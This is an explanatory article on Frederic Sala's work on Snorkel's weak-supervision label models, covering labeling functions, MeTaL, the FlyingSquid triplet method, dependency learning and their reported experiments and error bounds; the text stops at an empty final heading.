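# Frederic Sala's work on Snorkel and its label models

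## How Snorkel made training labels from noisy rules, 2016–2018

Snorkel is a method and software system for producing labelled examples to train machine-learning models. Researchers in Christopher Ré's group at Stanford University began it in 2016. Users write short rules, which are often wrong, instead of labelling examples one by one. A statistical model called the label model then estimates how far to trust each rule and combines the rules' answers into labels. Training on labels from cheap, error-prone sources is called weak supervision. Frederic Sala, who teaches at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and is listed by the company Snorkel AI as its chief scientist, did not co-write the first Snorkel papers. He came to the project from another field and co-wrote several later papers that worked out the label model's mathematics.

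Snorkel was a response to the high cost of labelled data. Deep neural networks often need tens of thousands to millions of labelled examples to reach their best performance, as Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) noted in *Snorkel*, the paper that presented the system. A set of that size is expensive when only a radiologist or a chemist can judge the examples. The team's collaborators also kept changing their class definitions partway through a project, and each change meant labelling again. *Snorkel and The Dawn of Weakly Supervised Machine Learning*, a post from Stanford DAWN, the research project that housed the work, calls hand-labelled data "entirely unsuitable" for tasks that change over time. That is too strong, since people can always relabel, but relabelling is expensive.

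Before Snorkel, people usually wrote labelling rules as a long script of if-then statements in a fixed order. The first rule that applied to an example set its label, so somebody had to decide in advance which rule would take priority when two disagreed. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) reported in *Data Programming* that experts often spent weeks or more tuning such scripts.

Snorkel replaces the fixed order with a pipeline of three steps. Users write labeling functions, short programs that each take a data point and return a label or abstain. The label model compares the functions' outputs and computes a probability for each possible true label. Those probabilities serve as training labels for the end model, the ordinary classifier that people go on to use.

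### Labeling functions

The 2017 paper's running example is a search through biomedical abstracts for statements that a chemical causes a disease. Each data point is a chemical and a disease that appear in the same sentence. One labeling function checks whether the word "causes" appears between the two names. It returns true if the chemical comes first and false if the disease does, and it abstains if the word is missing. Another function looks the pair up in the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, a catalogue of known links between chemicals and diseases, and returns true if the pair is in the "Causes" subset. A third returns false if the pair is in the database's "Treats" subset.

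Each of these rules will make mistakes. The word search would mislabel a sentence reporting that nobody has shown that a drug causes a disease. The database may list a true link that the sentence being labeled does not assert. The approach assumes that rules like these are quick to write and cover many data points, and that a user can edit one and rerun it over the whole collection when the task changes.

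Labels can also come from sources other than rules. In a task on the sentiment of tweets about the weather, Ratner and colleagues treated each of 102 crowd workers as a labeling function. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) includes pre-trained models and off-the-shelf text tools among the possible sources.

Running every function on every data point gives a table with a row for each data point and a column for each function. Most cells are blank. For the chemical-disease task, the team wrote 33 functions, and each data point received 1.8 votes on average. The label model uses only this table, not the text itself.

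### What a majority vote leaves out

Sala wanted the label model to account for the accuracy of each source and the correlations between sources. Taking the label that most functions chose, the simplest way to merge their votes, accounts for neither. In a talk that Snorkel AI later published, *Weak Supervision Modeling with Fred Sala* (2022), he compared the label model to a court that doesn't know whether the accused committed the crime and has only witnesses to go on. Counting the witnesses on each side would give them all the same weight, even though some are more reliable than others. Some may also have agreed on their story beforehand, in which case three matching statements are worth less than three independent ones.

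A small calculation shows how much accuracy alone can matter. Suppose that three sources are right 90%, 80% and 65% of the time, that they err independently, and that the labels +1 and −1 are equally common. The 90% source votes +1 and the other two vote −1. Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by the chance of seeing that vote if the true label is +1, divided by the chance of seeing it if the true label is −1:

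(0.90 / 0.10) × (0.20 / 0.80) × (0.35 / 0.65) = 9 × 0.25 × 0.538 = 1.21

Odds of 1.21 to 1 equal a probability of about 0.55, so the label model favours +1, against the majority. Unlike a majority vote, its output also shows how close the decision was.

Suppose a fourth source, which is right 65% of the time, votes −1. If it is independent of the others, the odds of +1 fall to 0.65 and the probability to 0.39, so the decision flips. If it is a copy of the existing 65% source, it adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.55. A model that assumes independence treats both cases the same way, so it counts the copied vote twice.

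The damage can be far worse when the model must also estimate the accuracies. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme case with ten functions. Five always vote identically and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes independence fits this data best by rating the five identical functions at 100% and the five good ones at 50%, because perfect accuracy would best explain perfect agreement among independent functions.

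### The true label as a hidden variable

The three-source calculation took the accuracies 90, 80 and 65 as given. In practice they are unknown, because nobody has recorded the correct answers needed to check each source. One can instead treat the true label as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity, then model how the votes depend on it and find the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable. These accuracies can be estimated from the patterns of agreement among sources, and Sala's later work made explicit how.

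The idea is much older than Snorkel. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records even when the patient's true response is not available. They used the EM algorithm, which infers the likely true answers from the current error rates, re-estimates the error rates from those answers, and repeats. They described it as "slow but sure". Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the model in modern form, with a frequency for each category and an error matrix for each rater. Each entry in the matrix is the probability that the rater gives a certain answer when a certain category is the true one. The matrix can show, for example, that a doctor rarely misses a cancer but often raises false alarms.

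Data programming, the 2016 method behind the first Snorkel, applied this to programs instead of human raters. Ratner and colleagues credited the crowdsourcing work and noted that their simplest model is equivalent to the basic crowdsourcing model. In that model, function *i* votes on a data point with probability β*ᵢ*, and a vote is correct with probability α*ᵢ*. For a given true label, a correct vote contributes a factor β*ᵢ*α*ᵢ*, a wrong vote β*ᵢ*(1 − α*ᵢ*), and an abstention 1 − β*ᵢ*. The abstention factor is the same for both labels, so it cancels out of the odds and an abstention is not evidence for either label. Fitting the model means choosing the α and β that make the recorded votes most likely, summing over the two possible true labels of every data point.

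Much of what was new was added around that core. Users could declare dependencies between functions, such as that two were near-duplicates or that one corrected another's mistakes. The end model trained on probabilities instead of fixed labels, so a data point with probability 0.55 counted 55% as a positive example and 45% as a negative one. The team also proved that, with a fixed number of labeling functions, the end model's error shrinks with the amount of *unlabelled* data at the same rate as it does with labelled data in ordinary training. Both need on the order of 1/ε² examples to reach an error of ε, up to logarithmic factors.

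The proof needs strong conditions. The votes must follow the assumed model, and once the votes on a data point are known, its other features must carry no further information about the true label. In tests on three text-extraction tasks, data programming gave a modest but consistent gain over the old if-then scripts, averaging 2.34 F1 points with the same functions. F1 runs here from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the model finds).

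### From method to system

The 2017 paper presented software that a biologist could use for data programming, from writing labeling functions to training a classifier. The software also looks for correlated functions automatically, a feature added because users had struggled to specify the correlations by hand.

Ratner and colleagues found that the label model helps most when a moderate number of functions vote on each data point. When few vote, there are hardly any conflicts to settle, and when very many vote, the majority is almost always right. On a radiology task with 2.3 votes per data point, weighting the functions by accuracy improved the labels by 7.0 percentage points over a majority vote. On a chemical-reaction task with 1.2 votes per data point, the improvement was only 0.1 points, and Snorkel's optimizer correctly predicted that users could skip the label model. Across six tasks,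 end models trained on the label model's probabilities beat those trained on unweighted averages of the votes by 0.5 to 5.5 points.

The end model is supposed to go beyond the rules, and often it did. All 33 labeling functions abstained on the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration," from one abstract, but the end model correctly identified a causal link. Across the chemical-disease task, recall rose from 30.4 for the label model alone to 54.3 for the end model. Precision fell from 52.3 to 38.8, and F1 rose from 38.5 to 45.3, compared with 47.3 for a model trained on hand labels. The proof of the 2016 theorem assumes that features carry no information beyond the votes, but they must carry some if they help where every function abstains. On a task of finding married couples in news articles, the end model did worse than the label model alone, scoring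 54.2 against 57.4.

The radiology task needed an end model because the labeling functions used doctors' written reports, while the end model used only the X-ray images. The end model scored 72.0 on a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks abnormal images above normal ones, compared with 76.2 when trained on hand labels. Users still needed a small hand-labeled set for development and another for testing. In the chemical-disease task, these sets had 888 and 4,620 examples.

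### The user study

The team used a two-day workshop for biomedical researchers to test whether writing rules saves time. They invited 15 people from 33 team applications, choosing applicants with little or no experience of Snorkel. All could program in Python, but 40% had little or no exposure to machine learning. The first day lasted seven hours and combined teaching with practice, including 2.5 hours for writing labeling functions. Participants worked on the task about married couples. One participant declined to write any functions, which left 14 scores.

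For comparison, the team bought labels from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. At about ten seconds per label, seven hours of work yields about 2,500 labels. The team trained models on 15 random samples of that size.

| | Models from participants' functions | Models from 7 hours of hand labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 30.4 | 20.9 |
| Best F1 | 48.7 | 29.5 |
| Worst F1 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

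Eight of the 14 participants matched or beat the hand-label models. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2019) added in a longer journal version, also titled *Snorkel*, that the participants did this with a median of ten functions, typically two lines of code each. The lowest scorers tended to write rules that caught too few negative examples.

The study's main result was that experts built models 2.8 times faster and 45.5% better with Snorkel. The speed figure is 7 hours divided by 2.5 hours, which excludes the time spent teaching people to use Snorkel. Someone who already knows Snorkel would save that time, but a newcomer spends the whole day either way. The baseline also depends somewhat on which hand labels are sampled. When the team drew 55 samples, the average rose to 22.5 and the best to 34.1. Snorkel's advantage remains after both corrections, but the study covered only one task and 14 people,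 six of whom fell short of the hand-label standard.

### Limits of the first version, and Sala's route to it

This version of Snorkel fitted a label model to one task at a time. If one source distinguished doctors from lawyers and another only distinguished people from organisations, there was no natural way to use either source's labels to interpret the other's.

Estimation was also slow, and users had to repeat it each time they revised their functions. The software used Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws random values from the current model to work out how to adjust it. With 100 functions and 10,000 data points, fitting a model with every pairwise correlation took roughly 45 minutes. When the team pooled all 125 functions from the user study and admitted many correlations, one fit took 57 minutes. Selecting only the strongest correlations cut this to 8 minutes and lowered F1 by less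 than one point, but the software still used Gibbs sampling.

Snorkel also gave each source a single accuracy, whereas Dawid and Skene had given each rater a full matrix of error rates. A rule that was nearly always right about healthy patients but often wrong about sick ones received one accuracy for both groups. The 2016 paper had described a more general model in which errors could depend on the true label, but the 2017 system did not include that dependence.

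Sala came from a related field, information theory, which is the mathematics of sending messages through noise. According to KDnuggets, he completed a doctorate in electrical engineering at UCLA in December 2016. There he worked on non-volatile memories, chips that keep data when the power is off. Their stored voltages drift over time and neighbouring cells disturb each other, so in *Novel Coding Strategies for Multi-Level Non-Volatile Memories* Sala used coding theory to make the stored data more reliable. In a 2021 Snorkel AI interview, *Applying Information Theory to ML With Fred Sala*, he recalled noticing that data is full of noise before anyone stores it, and that protecting it perfectly did not always make sense when learning algorithms tolerate some noise. He then became a postdoctoral researcher in Ré's group at Stanford, drawn partly, he said, because Ré immediately understood an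 esoteric problem he was working on. The Snorkel papers on Sala's own publication list begin in 2019 and include the one on MeTaL, a label model for several related tasks at once.

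## Combining sources that label related tasks, 2018–2019

MeTaL is a label model for sources that answer different but related questions. Ratner, Hancock and colleagues (2019) presented it in *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision*, which they posted in October 2018 and published at the artificial intelligence conference AAAI. Sala was one of the six authors. MeTaL replaced the slow sampling used in the first version of Snorkel with a calculation on a single matrix.

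A poster about the work, *MeTaL*, by Ratner, Hancock and colleagues, gives the example of tagging names in text as doctors, lawyers, hospitals or offices. The team split this job into three tasks. Task 1 separates people from organizations. Task 2 applies only to people and separates doctors from lawyers, while task 3 applies only to organizations and separates hospitals from offices. Each name has a list of three true labels, and only four lists are possible. For instance, a doctor is (Person, Doctor, not applicable), but no name can be (Organization, Doctor, not applicable).

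A source may vote on some tasks and leave others blank. One of the poster's rules votes Doctor if a medical term appears within three words of the name. Since every doctor is a person, that is also a vote for Person. In the phrase "leading the cardiology division at Saint Francis", the rule could wrongly vote Doctor for the hospital. An existing classifier that only separates people from organizations might vote Organization for the same name. These votes are on different tasks, but they can't both be right. Separate label models for each task would not detect this conflict, whereas MeTaL uses it to help estimate both sources' accuracy.

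### From agreement rates to accuracies

The method is easiest to follow with one yes/no task and the same three independent sources, which are right 90%, 80% and 65% of the time. The labels +1 and −1 are equally common, and no source abstains. The sources' accuracy scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, but in this example nobody knows how accurate they are. Comparing their votes still shows that the first two sources agree on 74% of data points and disagree on 26%. The difference, 0.48, is the covariance of their votes, which measures how much the votes vary together. The covariance is 0.24 for the first and third sources and 0.18 for the second and third. These numbers, with 1s on the diagonal, make up the observable matrix Σ_O.

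The true label can be added to the matrix as a fourth row and column. The new column, Σ_OS, contains the covariance between each source's votes and the true label. These covariances are the sources' accuracy scores, which the label model lacks.

The algorithm finds them from the inverse of the full matrix. Two sources linked only through the true label still have a positive covariance, because both tend to match that label, but their shared entry in the inverse is zero. This was already known for variables that follow a bell curve. *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models* (Loh and Wainwright, 2012) established versions of it for discrete variables such as votes, and the MeTaL team extended one of those results. If some sources are linked to each other, the matrix must also include variables for their joint votes.

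A standard formula for inverting a matrix in blocks then gives the paper's central equation:

K_O = Σ_O⁻¹ + zzᵀ

Here K_O is the part of the full inverse that concerns the sources, and Σ_O⁻¹ is the inverse of the observable matrix, so it can be computed. The unknown vector z has one number per source, and zzᵀ is the matrix of their pairwise products. If sources *i* and *j* have no link, their entry in K_O is zero, so *zᵢzⱼ* equals minus the corresponding entry in Σ_O⁻¹.

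In the example, inverting Σ_O gives:

*z₁z₂* = 0.606, *z₁z₃* = 0.213, *z₂z₃* = 0.090

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the last leaves *z₁*², which is about 1.44. Taking the square root gives *z₁* = 1.198, and the same steps give *z₂* = 0.506 and *z₃* = 0.178.

The last step turns z into accuracies with the formula Σ_OS = Σ_O z / √c, where c = (1 + zᵀΣ_O z) / Σ_S and Σ_S is the variance of the true label. In the example Σ_S is 1 and √c is 1.855, so the first source's accuracy score is

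(1.198 + 0.48 × 0.506 + 0.24 × 0.178) / 1.855 = 0.80

The other two are 0.60 and 0.30. All three values are correct, and the calculation used only agreement rates and the class balance, without any correct answers.

With real data the agreement rates are only estimates, so the equations rarely hold exactly. The algorithm therefore looks for the z that minimises the total squared mismatch over all unlinked pairs. This resembles matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table from some of its entries. Once the algorithm has reduced the votes to Σ_O, the remaining work does not depend on the number of data points. In his doctoral thesis, *Accelerating Machine Learning with Training Data Management* (2019), Ratner reported a more than hundredfold speed-up over Gibbs sampling.

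### When the answer is unique

With *m* independent sources, there are *m* unknowns and *m*(*m* − 1)/2 equations, one for each pair of sources. Two sources give one equation for two unknowns, which is too few. Three sources give three equations for three unknowns, and ten sources give 45 equations for ten unknowns.

When some sources are linked, the equations can have infinitely many solutions even if they outnumber the unknowns. Suppose four yes/no sources form two linked pairs. Each source has one unknown, and each pair adds another for its joint votes, so there are six unknowns and nine equations. But every equation multiplies an unknown from one pair by an unknown from the other, so doubling all the unknowns in the first pair and halving all those in the second would leave every product unchanged. A fifth source that is independent of the other four would fix this.

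Ratner and colleagues gave users a general test. Taking logarithms of the squared equations makes them linear, with the form log *zᵢ*² + log *zⱼ*² = a known number, and standard algebra shows whether they have a unique solution. Users can also do the test on a graph that joins every two variables *without* a direct link. If each connected part of this graph contains a loop with an odd number of edges, such as a triangle, the data determine the size of every *z*. The two linked pairs fail because their graph has only even loops. The test also assumes that no source guesses at random, because a random source has a *z* of zero and its equations contain no information about the other sources.

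The products don't determine the signs, because they stay the same if every *z* changes sign. The agreement rates in the example fit sources that are right 10%, 20% and 35% of the time as well as they fit sources that are right 90%, 80% and 65% of the time. The algorithm chooses the solution in which the sources are more accurate on average. One choice settles all the signs if the graph is connected, and a single source that is independent of all the others is enough to connect it. Otherwise each connected part needs its own choice, and assuming that every source beats chance is enough to make them all. In the balanced example, no amount of unlabeled data would reveal a wrong choice, and a user whose rules are mostly worse than guessing would get confident labels that are mostly wrong.

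### What the user must supply or assume

The user provides the unlabeled data, the sources, the task structure and the dependency structure. The dependency structure only has to show which sources are linked, since the algorithm estimates the strength of each link. Leaving out a real link is still a problem, because the algorithm then sets an entry to zero that should not be zero. The team pointed users who don't know the structure to separate methods for learning it.

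The method also needs the class balance, meaning how common each possible true label is. A user may know it already or estimate it from a small labeled sample. The paper's appendix describes how to estimate it without labels, from how often three independent sources give each combination of votes. Counting majority votes would give a biased estimate.

With four possible label lists, the general form of the equation has three columns of unknowns instead of one, and the known zeros do not determine them uniquely. The team therefore also assumed that a source spreads its errors evenly over the wrong answers. A source that mislabels a doctor would then be just as likely to vote for an office as for a lawyer, which is hard to believe. For the experiments, they used a more plausible version for hierarchies, which estimates a source's accuracy only on the branch it was written for and uses a fixed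 value elsewhere. MeTaL can thus give a source different accuracies for different true labels, which the 2017 system could not, but this simplified form is less detailed than the full error matrix that Dawid and Skene gave each rater.

### How fast the error shrinks

Ratner and colleagues proved that the expected error in the label model's parameters falls in proportion to n^(−1/2), where *n* is the number of unlabeled data points. Four times as much data halves the bound on the error. A second theorem carries this over to the end model. Compared with the best possible end model of the same type, the trained one has an extra expected loss of at most

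γ + 4|𝒴| · ‖μ̂ − μ*‖

where γ is the error from training the end model itself, |𝒴| is the number of possible label lists, and ‖μ̂ − μ*‖ is the distance between the estimated and true parameters.

Like the 2016 theory, the second theorem assumes that the label model is correctly specified and that the votes carry all the information about the true label. The authors said they meant these assumptions mainly to illustrate how the two errors are connected.

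The error shrinks at the same rate as in 2016. According to Ratner, the advance was that the new analysis covers the small numbers of labeling functions that people actually write, while earlier analyses needed thousands before their bounds were meaningful. The constants are still very large. For three independent sources and two classes, the bound on the parameter error starts with a factor of about 1,444/√n. That factor is 5.8 at 62,547 data points, the size of the paper's largest training set, and the remaining factors are all at least 1. Since the parameters are probabilities, a bound of that size rules out almost nothing. The theorem is useful for showing how the error shrinks with more data, but experiments are needed to measure its size.

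### Three experiments

The team tested MeTaL on three text-classification problems, each of which they split into a hierarchy of tasks:

- **Names.** The end model sorted names from OntoNotes, a collection of annotated text, into businesspeople, other people, companies and other organizations. There were 62,547 unlabeled training examples.
- **Relations.** It identified how two things mentioned in a text are related, such as a person and their place of residence, using 9,090 unlabeled examples from the TACRED dataset.
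- **Radiology reports.** It sorted reports from the OpenI collection into normal, non-urgent, urgent and emergent (needing immediate attention), using 2,630 unlabeled reports.

Each task had 13 sources on average, typically about four lines of Python each. They included text patterns, dictionary lookups and pre-trained models. The end model was always the same kind of neural network, with shared layers and a separate output for each task. Only its training labels changed. The majority-vote baseline started with the top task and worked down the hierarchy. Data programming fitted a separate label model to each task. The table gives the end model's accuracy on the final classes, in percent, averaged over ten runs.

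| Training labels | Names | Relations | Radiology reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hand-labeled set | 63.7 | 28.4 | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| Majority vote | 76.9 | 43.9 | 74.2 | 65.0 |
| Data programming | 78.4 | 49.0 | 75.8 | 67.7 |
| MeTaL | 82.2 | 56.7 | 76.6 | 71.8 |

The paper reports a gap of 20.2 points between MeTaL and hand labels, but the hand-labeled sets had only 200 to 350 examples. The poster's justification is that labeling them took about as long as developing the weak supervision. The comparison is therefore a fair test of how to spend a small amount of time, but it doesn't show how MeTaL compares with thousands of hand labels, and the paper has no such baseline. MeTaL needs no hand labels to estimate accuracies, but in these experiments the team used the hand-labeled examples to choose training settings for the weakly supervised models and to decide how to rebalance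 the classes.

Data programming is the more informative comparison because it used the same kind of evidence. MeTaL's lead over it was clearest on relations, at 7.7 points with 2,174 test examples. On radiology reports the lead was 0.8 points, or about three of the 378 test reports, and the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlapped. Those intervals reflect variation between training runs but not the choice of test examples, so they understate the uncertainty.

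In an ablation, the team added MeTaL's features one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the average gain of 4.1 points. Better handling of sources that only ever vote for one class added 2.8 points. Modeling the tasks jointly, the idea in the paper's title, added 1.3 points on average, with gains of 2.5 on relations, 1.2 on names and 0.2 on radiology reports.

One-class sources are common because people tend to write rules that vote for one label if they find a pattern and abstain if they don't. Suppose such a rule votes Doctor for 40% of doctors and 5% of lawyers. Its vote multiplies the odds of Doctor by 8. When it abstains, the odds should be multiplied by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, because the rule abstains more often on lawyers. The simple data-programming model ignored the evidence from abstentions.

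The label model's own accuracy varied more across individual tasks than the averages suggest. It beat a majority vote on nine of the 13 tasks, tied on one and lost on three. On one of the relation tasks, it scored 49.9, against 56.3 for the majority vote.

Training an end model on the label model's output scored 3.4 points higher on average than using that output directly. The gain was 7.0 points on names, which had the most unlabeled data, and 1.0 on radiology reports. The paper reports a gain of 2.1 points on relations, based on an end-model score of 57.4. The main results give that score as 56.7, which would make the gain 1.4.

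### What changed after the workshop paper

In June 2018, *Snorkel MeTaL* (Ratner, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) presented an earlier prototype of MeTaL at a workshop on data management for machine learning. Sala was not an author of that paper, which was written by Ratner, Hancock, Dunnmon, Roger Goldman and Ré. The AAAI paper added Sala, as fourth author, and Shreyash Pandey, and no longer listed Goldman.

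The workshop paper already had the main practical idea, a hierarchy of tasks with labeling functions at each level and one network trained on all of them. It tested the idea on financial news articles and radiology reports. Adding sources for the top-level task raised accuracy by 16.3 points on average. Learning the sources' accuracies with the label model raised the average by only 0.7 points, from 66.0 with equal fixed weights to 66.7.

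The prototype assumed that all labeling functions were independent once the true label was known. It estimated their accuracies by maximizing the probability of the observed votes, using belief propagation, which passes probabilities up and down the tree of tasks. The workshop paper contained no theorems and listed better theoretical support as future work. The AAAI paper added links between sources, the inverse-covariance equation, the uniqueness test and the error bounds.

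Sala joined between the two papers. The record does not establish who did what, so his training in information theory is not enough to credit him with the new mathematics. In his thesis, Ratner names Sala among many collaborators on the papers behind it and describes those papers as joint efforts, without attributing any particular result to Sala.

The team merged MeTaL into the main Snorkel software with version 0.9, but without part of its method. According to Snorkel's documentation, the label model is based on the AAAI paper, with a separate abstention probability for each true label, but currently treats all labeling functions as independent given the true label. It would therefore still count the evidence from two nearly identical labeling functions twice.

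## Correlated sources and faster estimation, 2019–2022

MeTaL estimated the sources' accuracies by searching for the numbers that best fit a matrix equation. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen, Sala and three Stanford colleagues, 2020) showed that a short formula, called the triplet method, can replace this search when labels are yes or no. The team built the method into a system named FlyingSquid. The formula is fast, but it gives wrong accuracies when sources copy each other, a problem Sala had already worked on in 2019.

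### Accuracy scores from three agreement rates

Code the votes λ and the true label *Y* as +1 or −1. A source's vote times the true label is +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong, and the average of that product is its accuracy score *a*. For two sources, multiplying the products together gives

(λ₁*Y*)(λ₂*Y*) = λ₁λ₂*Y*² = λ₁λ₂

The hidden label drops out because *Y*² is always 1. If one source's being right is independent of the other's being right, the average of the product is also the product of the averages:

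*a*₁*a*₂ = average of λ₁λ₂

The right-hand side is the two sources' rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement, which the votes show directly. For the three sources in the earlier examples, this gives

*a*₁*a*₂ = 0.48, *a*₁*a*₃ = 0.24, *a*₂*a*₃ = 0.18

Multiplying the first two values and dividing by the third gives *a*₁² = 0.64, so *a*₁ is 0.8. The same steps give 0.6 and 0.3 for the other two, so the sources are right 90%, 80% and 65% of the time. This matches MeTaL's answer but doesn't require inverting a matrix. As in MeTaL, the signs of the scores depend on the assumption that sources beat chance on average.

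Fu and colleagues credited earlier researchers with the idea. A 2013 crowdsourcing method by Joglekar and colleagues does the same calculation for independent workers who never abstain. FlyingSquid also handles abstentions, links between sources, and groups of related labels such as neighboring video frames. It represents each source by a pair of ±1 variables, which are opposite when the source votes and equal when it abstains. Scores fell by 25.6 points when the team replaced abstentions with random votes.

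The basic formula also requires each source to be equally accurate on both labels. A more general version, which solves a quadratic equation, does not. Weak sources can make the estimates from either version inaccurate, because the formula divides by an agreement rate that may be close to zero. The team's bound on the estimation error contains the factor 1/*a*⁵, where *a* is the lowest accuracy score. For a score of 0.3, that factor is about 412. FlyingSquid therefore combines the estimates from all possible triplets. Using one random triplet per source instead lowered performance by 23.8 points on average.

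### When two sources copy each other

Suppose that the 80% and 65% sources start to copy each other on some data points. Each is right as often as before, but their agreement figure rises from 0.18 to 0.40. The formula now gives different accuracies for all three sources:

| Source | True share correct | Estimate before copying | Estimate after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 95% |
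| 3 | 65% | 65% | 72% |

The best source now looks much worse than source 2. If source 1 votes +1 and the other two vote −1, the correct probability of +1 is 0.66, assuming the copying is equally common for both labels. A label model that uses the wrong estimates and treats the sources as independent would compute 0.07.

Detecting the copying requires more than these three sources, because three independent sources with accuracies of 77%, 95% and 72% would produce exactly the same agreement figures of 0.48, 0.24 and 0.40.

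### Learning which sources are linked

*Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019), by Paroma Varma, Sala and colleagues, presented a way to find the links between sources from their votes alone. MeTaL users had to supply these links themselves. The new method started from MeTaL's equation, in which the inverse of the observable matrix equals K_O − zzᵀ. Varma and Sala contributed equally as first authors.

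It can do so because the two parts have different structures. K_O is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero, because most pairs of sources have no link. The matrix zzᵀ has rank one, so a single number per source determines all its entries. Ten sources form 45 pairs, and if ten numbers fit 44 of them but not the last, the last pair is probably linked. Robust principal component analysis (robust PCA) is a standard way to split a matrix into sparse and low-rank parts. The team's version penalizes non-zero entries in the sparse part, then counts every entry above a chosen threshold as a link.

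Varma and colleagues also worked out how much unlabeled data the method needs to recover every link. In the table, *m* is the number of sources and *d* is the largest number of links any source has.

| Method | Data needed grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Earlier structure learning for weak supervision | *m* log *m* |
| Earlier general method for hidden variables | *d*²*m* |
| New analysis, limited number of clusters with links of uneven strength | *d*²*m*^τ, with τ between 0 and 1 |
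| New analysis, one dominant cluster of linked sources | *d*² log *m* |

The last rate is the best possible even when the true labels are known. In simulations with 200 sources and a dominant cluster, the method could find the links with fewer data points than sources. Without such a cluster, neither it nor the earlier method worked well with so little data.

The team then trained end models on four real tasks, with these F1 scores:

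| Task | Sources | Assuming independence | Earlier structure learning | Robust PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone tumors in X-rays | 17 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Chemicals and diseases | 33 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| Film plots | 5 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 |
| People in photographs | 3 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 63.9 |

The largest gain over assuming the sources were independent was 4.64 points, on bone tumors. For that task, the method found two groups of three sources, one based on the sharpness of a tumor's edge and the other on its shape. The largest gain over earlier structure learning was 4.41 points, on photographs, where the earlier method had found no links.

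The theory does not cover these four tasks. To guarantee that the split into two parts is unique, the paper asks for at least

*m* ≥ 40.96 *d*² × (*c*_max *a*_max / *c*_min *a*_min)²

where the *c* and *a* terms are the largest and smallest correlations among the sources and the largest and smallest accuracies. In the most favorable case, no source has more than one link and both ratios equal 1, which still requires 41 sources. Each linked source in the tumor task had two links, which raises the minimum to 164, and the task had 17 sources.

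The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can still work when the condition does not hold. The photograph result is harder to explain, because a model with no links usually fits the agreement rates of three sources perfectly, as in the copying example. The method could hardly have found its one link from those rates. The choice of penalty and threshold probably mattered at least as much as the agreement rates.

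### What FlyingSquid gained in speed

On three text benchmarks, FlyingSquid fitted its label model 440, 54 and 5.2 times faster than the earlier software, or 170 times faster on average. The earlier software used gradient descent, which makes a long series of small adjustments. Its slowest fit took only 7.5 seconds, so few users would notice the difference.

FlyingSquid's speed matters for video, where neighboring frames tend to have the same label. A 2019 label model for sequential data, also by Sala and colleagues, took between 249 and 398 seconds to fit on each of four video tasks, while FlyingSquid took less than half a second. The largest speed-up, about 4,000 times, was on finding commercials in television news, where the time fell from 265.6 seconds to 0.067.

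These times exclude training the end model, which can take hours. In a 2020 blog post about the work, *Towards Interactive Weak Supervision with FlyingSquid*, Fu, Chen and colleagues pointed out that users can sometimes skip that step. When the task was to find interviews with the US senator Bernie Sanders, the label model scored 93.0 F1 and the end model 91.9. One of the sources was a face classifier already trained on thousands of pictures of him. In a case like this, a user can edit a rule and see the effect on the final labels almost at once.

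The faster method was about as accurate as the slower ones, and sometimes more so. On the text tasks, end models trained on its labels beat those trained on the earlier software's labels by 0.5 to 4.9 F1 points. On video, its results ranged from 0.3 points worse than the sequential model's to 2.5 points better. Its advantage over a majority vote varied much more, from 0.5 points on commercials to 33.9 on interviews.

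In the 2022 talk published by Snorkel AI, Sala said that triplets work very well for yes/no labels but less well when there are more options, because *Y*² is then no longer always 1. Snorkel's default at the time was instead the inverse-covariance method, which is harder to compute but handles more kinds of label. Robust PCA was also available in one of the more advanced label models, but Sala called it "incredibly finicky".

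### The cost of a wrong model

MeTaL's guarantee for the end model assumed that the label model could describe the data exactly. Fu and colleagues dropped that assumption and added a term to the bound:

2√(2 KL)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the label model's probabilities are from the true ones. More data does not shrink the KL term, and nobody can compute it without the true labels. The term also stops being informative once KL reaches 0.125, because it then equals 1, the maximum possible loss in the theorem. A label model that gave a probability of 50% wherever the true probability was 75% would already have a KL above 0.125.

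*Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang, Sala and colleagues, 2021) measured the damage from unmodeled links more directly, separating it into two errors. First, the model double counts when it combines votes, even if it has the right accuracies. Second, the accuracies can be wrong, but only when the model estimates them without labels. More unlabeled data does not remove this second error, and the bound on it grows with the number of unmodeled links divided by the number of sources.

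Taking the median over all triplets can remove the error caused by linked sources. With ten sources, each source belongs to 36 triplets. If only sources 2 and 3 are linked, the link spoils one of the 36 estimates for source 1 and eight of the 36 for source 2, so the median stays close to the right value. The proof requires more than five sources, no source with more than one link, and enough data.

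Chen and colleagues tested this on 40,000 film reviews, using simple word rules as sources. Random triplets gave an F1 score of 64.8, and the median gave 68.1. Estimating the accuracies from the true labels of all 40,000 reviews gave 71.8, so the median closed just under half the gap. The team had expected real sources to have many weak correlations that it could not fully correct.

Accuracies estimated from 40 labeled reviews gave a score of 64.7, and those estimated from 120 gave 68.9. For estimating accuracies, 40,000 unlabeled reviews were therefore about as useful as 40 labeled ones when the method used random triplets, and as useful as around 100 when it used the median.

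### The case for dropping the label model

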